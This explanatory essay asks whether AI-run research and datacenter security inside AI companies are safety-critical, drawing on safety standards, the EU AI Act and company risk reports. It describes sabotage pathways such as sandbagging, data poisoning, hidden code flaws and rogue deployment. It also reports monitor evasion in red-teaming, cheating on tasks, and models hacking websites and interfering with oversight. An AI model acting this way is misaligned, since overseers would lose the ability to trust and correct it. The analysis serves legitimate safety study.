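# Whether AI research automation and datacenter security are safety-critical, and how to limit AI use inside AI companies

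## How the question arose and what AI now does inside AI companies

AI companies use their own most capable models to write code, run experiments and help protect their computers. Engineers call a function safety-critical when its failure can cause severe harm that nothing else reliably stops, as with an airliner's flight controls or a nuclear reactor's cooling system. In mid-2025, it was mostly a hypothetical question whether the work AI does inside AI companies is also safety-critical, and what limits it should have if so. The question has become practical because the companies have since handed much of that work to AI.

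### The exchange of mid-2025

The question took its current form in the comments on *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?*, a short post that Gary Marcus published on 30 June 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude). He argued that an AI system must be able to follow rules before anyone can align it, or get it to do what its developers intend. The models of the time could explain the rules of chess and still break them. He wrote that such systems should not run armies or infrastructure, so perhaps the world should pause the wide rollout of generative AI in safety-critical domains until it follows rules far more reliably.

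The chess evidence concerned models such as OpenAI's o3, which are now well out of date. Some readers had other doubts about the argument. One pointed out that people don't follow rules reliably either, yet organisations get dependable decisions by having people check one another. The same could work for AI, this reader suggested.

One of the commenters had published an essay six days earlier, *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), which is optimistic about getting AI to follow instructions. The commenter agreed with Marcus that nobody should put a system, AI or not, into a safety-critical domain without extensive testing, but thought this was uncontroversial. They also doubted that "pause" was the right word, since such deployment did not seem to have started.

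Another commenter then asked whether AI R&D and datacenter security count as safety-critical domains. The commenter was concerned about what happens when a company has large numbers of very capable AI systems coding on their own and monitoring its datacenters, much as employees would, but did not claim that companies had already handed over this work to a worrying degree. Like human insider threats, these systems could sabotage the company's safety and security work. They could also sabotage their successor models, so that a fault in one generation passes into the next. If this happened while AI was rapidly improving AI, the result might be a superintelligent system with the wrong aims. The commenter thought people should intervene before then, even though such a system would still be inside the datacenter.

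The essayist replied in the thread under *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?* that both labels are "a little too broad". In datacenter security, a company could use even 2025 models for anomaly detection (flagging unusual activity). The essayist considered this use positive and saw no reason to pause it, as long as the model adds to existing protection, replaces no human staff, and isn't relied on to catch everything. In AI research, the essayist was also fine with a model working inside containers (sealed-off computing environments) while human employees supervise it. Letting models carry out large training runs on their own, with little or no supervision, was "a completely different matter".

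Both of them thought of AI as a kind of employee. The essayist compares a current model to an employee whose skills the company can measure and who has a small chance of doing something completely crazy. Such an employee is useful under supervision but shouldn't be fully trusted with sensitive infrastructure. The essayist thinks the harder period will come when models fail so rarely that companies are tempted to trust them anyway.

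The questioner and the essayist disagree less than they seem to. The questioner worried about many agents coding and monitoring on their own, and the essayist would also refuse to allow something close to that. They differ on what to call safety-critical. The questioner applied the term to a whole field of work, while the essayist judged each arrangement by what the model can do, who checks it, and what depends on its being right.

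The same distinction came up twice more in the thread. When a third commenter objected that healthcare already used AI heavily, the essayist answered that a model is safety-critical if it is connected to a surgical robot, but not if it helps with medical paperwork. When someone else raised intelligence work, a different participant replied that human analysts routinely sift unreliable information and can treat a model's output as another noisy source. That participant considered the use safety-critical once the model recommends actions and no human vets them.

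This is a sensible way to sort clear cases, but much of what AI companies now do falls between the essayist's two examples, an extra alarm and an unsupervised training run. One case in between is an AI system that writes most of a company's code while people review what they can.

### Some basic terms

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. They make a model through a training run, a computation on a very large number of chips that adjusts a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, step by step until the model performs well. The weights are stored as ordinary computer files, and anyone who copies them has the model, which is one reason datacenter security matters so much.

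A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is a model with tools that let it open files, run programs and read the results. It chooses its own next step, sometimes for hours without a person in between, so its mistakes take effect directly.

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not intend. This can happen without anything like malice, as when an agent asked to make a program pass its tests weakens the tests. Sabotage is a more serious form, in which a model's own actions damage research, code, safeguards or decisions against its developers' wishes.

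Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, defined internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". A slightly wider definition is more useful, covering a company's use of a model for its own work whether or not it also sells the model. A model with access to the company's code can damage that code just as badly if customers use the model too.

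Apollo Research identified several ways a company's internal use of a model may differ from public use. The safeguards may be weaker, and the company may start using the model before it has finished assessing it. The model may have permissions that no customer could give it, such as permission to change the company's code or issue commands to its infrastructure. It may also do work that outsiders never ask of it, especially building its own successor, and its users may include other AI systems.

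*Machines of Faithful Obedience*, though optimistic, raises a related worry. A company that kept its best models to itself and used them only to build the next ones would miss what it could learn from public release, because internal testing cannot reproduce the complications of real use. A training run larger than any before it also has no precedent in the model's training data. The essay argues that competition discourages companies from hoarding models, because when rivals have models of similar strength, the one that releases its model gains customers. This incentive is real, but it affects only how long a company keeps a model to itself and does not limit what the model does inside the company in the meantime.

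### Three things called a pause

Several readers complained that Marcus's title suggested a case for stopping AI development while the text argued for something else. The key word in the title can refer to at least three different measures.

A pause in development means that companies stop training more capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable way for laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together, and argued that a company pausing alone would only change who leads.

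Pausing the public release of a finished model protects the public from misuse of that model, but the company can still use it for its own research, so the risks of internal deployment remain.

Pausing one kind of use stops a particular application, such as training runs that no person supervises, but leaves the model in service. Marcus proposed this kind of pause, and the questioner in effect proposed one for AI companies themselves.

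One commenter replied to Marcus that his argument, taken at face value, supports more development, because models that cannot follow rules should be kept out of the army and improved until they can. Another thought that a pause on use would turn into a pause on development. This commenter argued that more capable models should have less freedom and fewer tools, until a sufficiently capable and unaligned model gets almost no deployment, "including internally", and that limits that strict would make development uneconomical. The point was somewhat abstract in 2025, but it has more force now because a company that relies on AI for most of its engineering cannot withdraw AI from that work without slowing everything else.

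### How much of the work AI now does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most figures. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to The Next Web, Claude produced so much of this code that human review became the bottleneck.

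By September the share had passed 90%, according to the prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before going public. In the same filing, Anthropic reported that the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, and that the value of Claude's internal use, at customer prices, was more than 250 times its January level. Since April that value has exceeded the company's spending on staff, excluding pay in shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

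The filing's list of tasks is perhaps more informative than its percentages. Claude increasingly runs experiments, prepares training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code, so AI now does some of the checking too. Anthropic also warns, at the head of the filing's 88 risk factors, that its models have in the past behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* singled out this passage.

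Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole batch of changes, and did not disclose how much of the code is deployed without human revision. Anthropic acknowledges that no outside party has verified several of its internal metrics. The number also serves as advertising, because Anthropic sells a coding agent.

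AI's share of the code is not its share of the research, which Anthropic measures separately. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure is for August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is Anthropic's name for a grade of work (AL4 on its own scale) that Claude does under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to assign the grades, so the rise is more informative than the level, but even the rise depends on the models having graded consistently.

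OpenAI made a comparable claim the same month in "Research acceleration" (September 2026). It said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

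All of these numbers come from the companies themselves. The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Researchers from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was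 not the cause.

A doubling is far less than the 45-fold growth in code or the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much individual and company gains can differ. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If half of the work goes twelve times as fast, the whole goes only about 1.85 times as fast. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why pressure grows on the remaining slow work, including human review, as the rest speeds up.

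METR also found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, summarised the finding by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The finding supports the essayist's picture of supervised work more than the questioner's of autonomous staff, at least for now and at one company.

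The assessment is hard to judge from outside, so the public has to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, which is plausible, was that the details could help other developers go faster.

The assessment showed that the latest gains came from models Anthropic had not released, and that Anthropic had finished training the earliest of them in July, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included the unreleased models.

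There is much less evidence about datacenter security. The figures on merged code, Claude-led research and the pace of progress all concern AI development, and none of them measures how much of the work of protecting computers and model weights these companies now leave to their models.

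## What makes a use of AI safety-critical

The questioner in the 2025 exchange asked about whole fields of work, but safety engineers apply the term "safety-critical" to a function, a particular thing that a system has to do. An airline's flight controls and its booking website belong to the same industry, but only a failure in the flight controls can bring down an aircraft. Whether AI research or datacenter security is safety-critical depends on what the AI does there and what happens when it goes wrong.

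### Safety functions and how often they may fail

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is an international standard for safety systems that depend on electronics or software. More specific standards for machinery, process plants and nuclear power build on it. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to people's health, including indirectly through damage to property or the environment. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs, such as a sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to inputs.

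The guide's main example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Workers lift the cover to clean the blade, which must stop before it can cut them. Engineers first analyse the hazard to define the safety function, which is what the system must do. Here, once the cover rises 5 mm, the system must cut the motor's power and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. The engineers then assess the risk, based on how bad the injury could be and how often people lift the cover, to determine how dependable the function must be. That requirement applies to everything the function depends on, including the switch, the wiring, the brake and any critical action by a human operator.

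The standard has four safety integrity levels, which grade dependability from 1 (the lowest) to 4. A later overview, IEC (2022), describes the level as a property of a safety function, so a whole industry can't have one. For a function that acts only when needed, like the blade's brake, level 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100. Level 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

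Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives hourly rates of dangerous failure for functions that run all the time. Level 1 allows between one failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million, and level 4 allows between one in 100 million hours and one in a billion. The highest rate allowed is therefore about one dangerous failure in 11 years of running at level 1, and one in 11,000 years at level 4.

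A company would struggle to show that a language model meets figures like these. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, the company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. The loosest failure rate at level 1 would take only about 30 tests. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, or if an intruder searched for inputs that it gets wrong. IEC notes in the guide that IEC 61508 doesn't cover precautions against unauthorised people interfering with a safety system, so the standard is an incomplete basis for security work.

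### Severity and control

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, assesses software by its degree of control instead of its failure rate. The department reasons that most software is specific to one application, so nobody can estimate its chance of failure from past data the way they would for hardware. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, call this method a unique feature of the standard. The details below follow the 2012 text, though GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 version as current.

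The method starts with the severity of the harm. A catastrophic accident could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. The department reserves the term safety-critical for these two categories, which rank above marginal and negligible accidents.

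Next, the engineers rate how much control the software has on a five-step scale from autonomous to no safety impact. They combine this rating with severity into an index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: it acts, and nothing can step in before the harm | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: it acts, but independent safeguards have time to step in; or people must act at once on what it displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
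| Redundant fault-tolerant: someone or something else must complete its commands, and independent backups exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it informs decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum work, which the standard calls the level of rigor. At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. They don't have to analyse the code at index 2, or the code and design at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing.

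If a team does not do the index 1 work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal acceptance of a high risk. Slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, quote a similar rule from the military's software safety handbook, which says analysts should assume that a piece of software fails every time if they have no supporting evidence about it.

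### Two cases from an AI company

Suppose an agent starts large training runs with nobody watching. The severity depends on which harms count. The standard covers death, injury, illness, and damage to equipment, property or the environment, so a wasted training run doesn't fit well unless the company treats a ruined model as damaged property. The run could also produce a successor with aims its developers didn't intend, and that successor might later cause deaths. Those deaths would be many steps removed from the run, but assume for now that they count and that the severity is catastrophic.

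If nobody monitors the agent and nothing else can stop it, it is autonomous and gets index 1. Adding an independent cut-off that has time to halt a bad run would make the agent semi-autonomous, but for catastrophic harm the index would still be 1. The index falls to 2 only if someone else has to complete the command, for example by approving each run, and independent backups cover each known hazard.

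The company also probably can't meet the requirements of Index 1. Engineers can inspect the ordinary program around a model, but the model's behaviour comes from its weights, which nobody can read line by line like code. To follow the standard, the company would have to formally accept a high risk or give the agent less control. It could also try to persuade a regulator with other evidence, for instance in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

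Suppose a detector flags unusual activity in a datacenter and people check its alerts. The harm it guards against, such as the theft of model weights, could again be catastrophic. If the staff would catch an intruder by other means anyway, the detector is only influential and gets index 3. The company still has to analyse the detector's requirements and architecture and test it in depth.

If the staff stop looking elsewhere and rely on the alert, a missed alert lets the harm happen. Under the standard, the display is then semi-autonomous and its index changes to 1, even though the program and the staff are the same as before. For the same reason, the essayist accepted anomaly detection only as an addition to existing protection.

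The method was written for software that controls hardware, such as weapons and vehicles, so in both cases someone has to judge how well its categories fit an agent that controls other software. This is a weakness, but the method is still useful because it requires the company to state what it relies on.

### The narrower legal sense in the EU

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in Annex III and places extra duties on their providers. Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical infrastructure. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*, this means critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A datacenter may count as critical digital infrastructure, so whether AI used in running one is high-risk depends largely on what counts as a safety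 component.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that definition in July 2026. The new wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A component fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance don't fulfil a safety function, according to recital 7, one of the regulation's introductory explanatory paragraphs. Lawmakers were concerned that the old definition could class systems as high-risk when the risk didn't justify it.

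Recital 55 of the AI Act narrows the idea further for infrastructure. As quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it says safety components directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health and safety and property. Systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres may qualify, but components for use "solely for cybersecurity purposes" don't. Somewhat oddly, this means that an AI system that only protects an AI company's model weights from hackers is not a safety component, however important that protection is, while one that runs the fire alarms in the same datacenter may be high-risk.

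An agent that starts training runs also seems to fall outside point 2, because its purpose is to build models and it doesn't directly protect the datacenter or anyone in it. A lawyer could rely on the second half of the definition, which only requires that a failure endanger people, but would then have to explain why the word "directly" in the recital doesn't exclude the agent.

The legal test also treats human supervision differently from the engineering method. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't stop a system from being high-risk, because only its intended purpose matters. Under MIL-STD-882E, requiring a person to complete the command can lower the index. The legal approach is easier to apply from outside, since a regulator can read a stated purpose but can't easily see how closely staff check an alert. But a company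 can come to depend on a tool far more than its stated purpose suggests.

The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges. Even a system listed in Annex III isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

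The Act's exclusion for research may not cover all of an AI company's internal work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read that exclusion, Article 2(6), as exempting only systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that the company also sells to customers would be unlikely to meet that condition. The Act can also apply when a company puts a system into service for its "own use", although Kwon and Casper note that key boundaries remain untested.

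A system that falls outside the exclusion still isn't necessarily high-risk. The Act could cover an agent that builds AI models without imposing any of the high-risk duties, leaving aside the separate rules for general-purpose models.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. Lawmakers have moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to PLMJ's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*.

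### Direct harm or harm through later AI systems

Recital 55 and the strictest engineering definition both depend on the word "directly". The US Department of Defense defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure "will directly result" in a catastrophic or critical accident. On this narrow reading, the agent that starts training runs isn't safety-critical, because nobody gets hurt when a run goes wrong. On the broad reading, a use is also safety-critical if its failure could lead to a catastrophe through a later AI system. The questioner in 2025 had this indirect harm in mind.

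The best argument for the narrow reading is that it keeps the term useful. Engineers can trace the few steps from a failed brake to an injured hand and test each one. When the steps run through AI systems nobody has built yet, there is no accident record, and experts disagree about how likely most of the steps are. If the number of steps doesn't matter, the company's electricity supply and textbooks are safety-critical too. The work at index 1 is expensive, so a company that had to do it for everything would probably do it badly.

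Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* makes the best case for the broad reading. It describes a company that unknowingly uses a scheming model, which covertly pursues its own aims, to automate its research or even to replace its safety researchers. The model could gain access and resources through this work without anyone noticing. The company could then lose control of its AI before releasing anything, so a rule that applied only after direct harm to the public would come too late.

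Regulation starts earlier in other industries. Apollo Research found that rules for biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides limit internal access and use. Kwon and Casper add that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before starting.

Safety engineering also covers some indirect causes of harm. Under the Department of Defense's looser definition, an item is safety-critical if it could contribute to a severe hazard or is a means of reducing one. The IEC overview cites a British study of 34 incidents in which control systems failed, mostly relevant to chemical plants and machinery. More than 60% of the failures were already in the systems before they entered service, and a faulty specification was the primary cause in 44%. The sample is small and the technology is older, but the study shows that accidents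 often start in development, which is the kind of work AI companies are now automating.

The broad reading is more convincing, but indirect harm should count only when someone can describe the steps that lead to it and the checks along the way are weak. The reliability of those checks matters more than the number of steps. A bug in a widely used programming tool can reach millions of people, but tests, other developers and users catch most such bugs along the way. A flaw that one model passes to its successor may face no comparable check, especially if AI also writes the tests.

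### The healthcare examples

In the thread under *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?*, the essayist also considered a chatbot that answers questions from doctors or patients. They wouldn't call it safety-critical, since it doesn't make decisions on its own. Together with the surgical robot and the medical paperwork, it makes a good test because none of these healthcare uses has anything to do with building AI.

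Robotic surgery is clearly safety-critical on either reading, because a wrong movement can directly injure or kill the patient and a surgeon may not have time to step in.

Documentation is mostly harmless, but some errors in it can injure people. An error in a billing letter costs money, but if an AI system leaves an allergy out of a patient's record, the next doctor may prescribe the wrong drug. A pharmacist or the patient might notice, in which case the AI is one influence among several. But if everyone trusts the record, nothing else would prevent the harm, so the task is safety-critical.

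The essayist is least convincing on chatbots. The IEC counts a decision-support tool as a safety-related system if its wrong results affect safety, even though a person makes the decision. A doctor who checks a chatbot's answer against test results and their own training can use it reasonably safely. But a patient at home who asks whether chest pain can wait until morning may have nothing to check the answer against. The patient still makes the decision, legally and practically, but the chatbot's answer may determine what they decide.

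These verdicts stay the same if we also count harm caused through later AI systems, because none of the three uses shapes those systems. This weakens the objection that the broad reading would make everything safety-critical. In healthcare, the difficult question is how much people rely on the output, which is also how the two versions of the datacenter detector differ.

### Three working tests

Based on these definitions, a use of AI inside an AI company is safety-critical if it could cause severe harm and the company can't count on either an independent safeguard to stop the harm or people to notice and undo it in time.

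To judge severity, a company should consider the worst credible outcome as well as the usual one. Most failed training runs, for example, only waste money. The top two severity categories in MIL-STD-882E are a reasonable threshold for physical harm and large losses. Harm through a later AI system also counts, if someone can describe how it would happen.

When asking what else would stop the harm, the company should count only safeguards that wouldn't fail for the same reason as the AI. A second copy of the same model may well share its blind spots, and a reviewer who approves everything adds no protection. The US Department of Defense ranks five kinds of safeguard from most to least effective: removing the hazard, changing the design, adding devices that interrupt an accident, providing warnings, and using procedures and training. For severe hazards, it advises against relying on procedures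 and training alone. A written rule that staff must review an agent's work is therefore weak protection if the agent can go ahead without the review.

Noticing a failure and undoing it are separate problems. A bad code change is often easy to reverse once someone finds it. If model weights are stolen, the company may discover the theft within an hour and still be unable to undo it, because it can't recall the copies the thief has made. A flawed successor model falls in between, because the company can delete it, but only if someone finds the flaw before other systems depend on the model. One commenter in the 2025 thread imagined people who are nominally in charge of AI research but rely on AI systems for simplified explanations of the new methods. In that situation, a flaw could go unseen for months even though the company could still reverse it.

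## Whether AI research automation is safety-critical

In 2025, the questioner worried that AI systems doing a company's research could pass a fault on to their successors. This worry rests on four premises: agents write training code, training data and safety tests; a fault in this work can alter later models or weaken the safeguards around them; the fault can go unnoticed for a long time; and the resulting harm can be catastrophic. A task is safety-critical if all four hold for it.

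### What the agents work on

The premise about what agents do is largely documented. Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February, that it was using Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, for research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, "in settings both with and without human operators". The model also generated data. By October, Anthropic's models were increasingly doing research meant to make AI safer, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

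Most of this work is harmless, of course. An agent that tidies up documentation or corrects the labels on a chart won't change how the next model behaves. This is a good reason not to call the whole field safety-critical. But an agent may do harmless and sensitive work with the same permissions and in the same codebase, and even a small share of sensitive tasks adds up. If agents did 100,000 tasks a week and one in 1,000 touched training data or a safety test, that would be 100 sensitive tasks a week. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

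Anthropic thinks the likelihood of serious harm depends on what the models can do and how people use them. It would consider serious harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing that work. It would consider it "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior engineers do. Anthropic now seems to be in between, because its researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant but can't easily review all the code it writes.

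### How a fault reaches later models

Anthropic's name for this risk in February was sabotage, which it limited to interference with an organisation's systems or decisions that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The company listed eight pathways, and kept essentially the same list in its August report. Five of them take place inside the AI company:

- Deliberately weak work on safety research, which Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging. A model holds back effort across many tasks, so safety research falls behind even though no single piece of work contains an obvious error.
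- Targeted sabotage of safety research. A model tampers with one important piece of work, such as an experiment that the company will use to choose a safety method.
- Hidden flaws in code. A model leaves a weakness in the company's software that a later, misaligned model could use.
- Poisoned training data. A model that writes or filters data for its successor adds material that gives the successor unwanted aims or habits.
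- A rogue internal deployment. A model keeps running on the company's own computers without permission and outside its monitoring.

In the other three, a model copies its own weights to outside computers, undermines research at another AI developer, or distorts decisions in a major government.

Anthropic measures sabotage by how much it raises the chance of a catastrophe. This is its answer to the objection that the harm from the five internal pathways is too indirect to count, since none of them is a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that would raise the chance of a catastrophe by about half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. If the loss from a catastrophe stays the same, the expected harm rises by the same proportion.

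Someone who thinks *p* is close to zero will consider the addition negligible too, and evidence about code or data is unlikely to change their mind. People who take *p* seriously can easily describe how poisoned data would lead to harm. An agent writes poisoned training examples, the company trains a new model on them, and that model learns the fault and may write data for the next one. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledged in its October share-offering filing that flaws passed between models could be "difficult to detect or remediate".

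A fault can spread this way without any bad intent. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's February definition included "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but the August one leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. thezvi objects that the recent events at OpenAI leading up to its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face involved mostly incidental harm, including accidental corruption of OpenAI's model training process. The February definition is better for deciding what is safety-critical, because an accidental flaw in training data can do as much damage as a deliberate one.

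### Whether anyone would notice

Companies use tests, monitoring software and human reviewers to catch faults. Anthropic relies heavily on such checks in its August report. It reasons that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do serious damage, and that many of these attempts would happen where the company monitors. In its view, at least one would probably raise an alarm, and staff would then deal with the problem.

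METR examined part of this reasoning in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March, rather than a single model. The companies let METR test internal models, read their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and review non-public evidence. According to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, it asked what harm agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would get the chance.

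METR's main finding was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments, according to a second summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). The summary also reports that monitors caught over 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios, and that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. It is machine-made, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

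A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Playing the part of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. This is reassuring only while models have to write out their plans and companies read them.

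METR's report focuses on agents that intentionally cause harm within an AI company. It excludes an important part of the problem, which METR calls the indirect undermining of human control. Accidental flaws in a successor AI are therefore outside its scope, and weak safety research may be too. METR also needed the participating companies' approval to publish any non-public evidence.

Anthropic's reasoning about repeated attempts depends on the monitor's misses being independent. At the reported catch rate of 80%, the chance that three independent attempts in a row get through is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if the monitor has a blind spot for one kind of behaviour, a model could repeat that behaviour a hundred times without raising an alarm. thezvi adds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misaligned behaviour, so a dangerous kind might not stand out.

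Two of Anthropic's mistakes suggest that faults can last a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons didn't run on conversations with contractors. As far as anyone has reported, nobody was trying to hide this. Models also had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, thezvi notes, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large review of past records, which it started after the events at OpenAI. Both were setup failures rather than sabotage, and a model trying to hide something should be harder to catch.

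Anthropic also admits in the filing that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour, IBTimes UK reported. Models, including Anthropic's own, have tried to interfere with the mechanisms that evaluate, grade or oversee them. Some AI systems the industry uses to assess other models have misbehaved too. Anthropic expects that its evaluations, monitoring and controls could become less effective as its models become more capable.

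Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in such a filing, so its statements about what "could" happen are weak evidence. The statement that monitoring doesn't cover every deployment is stronger evidence because it describes the present and makes the company look worse. But outsiders can't learn from it how large the gaps are, or whether they affect the most sensitive work.

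### Whether present models intend harm

The premise about catastrophic harm is the hardest to assess. The best reason to doubt it is that current models show little sustained intent to cause harm. In February, Anthropic did not believe that Claude Opus 4.6 had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the risk of sabotage. After its models broke into outside systems during evaluations, the company found no evidence that they had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight, according to IBTimes UK.

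Experiments give more cause for concern. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that some frontier models, acting as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations, covertly changed code, and some mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Both actions closely resemble pathways on Anthropic's list. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the results show that models can behave this way but not how often they do so in actual use.

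It is also difficult to show that a model lacks hidden aims. Much of Anthropic's August case depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being noticed. Anthropic's earlier *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covered one model, listed opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action among the relevant capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that if the claim about covert capabilities is wrong, many of the August report's other claims fail too. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so.

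The objection about intent is therefore a good reason to think that deliberate sabotage is unlikely today. It is a weaker reason to rule out catastrophe from research automation, because an agent with no aims of its own can introduce a flaw into the training of a much more capable successor, which may then cause the harm. Catastrophe is credible enough to count when judging severity, even though nobody can estimate its probability well.

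### Why Anthropic raised its rating

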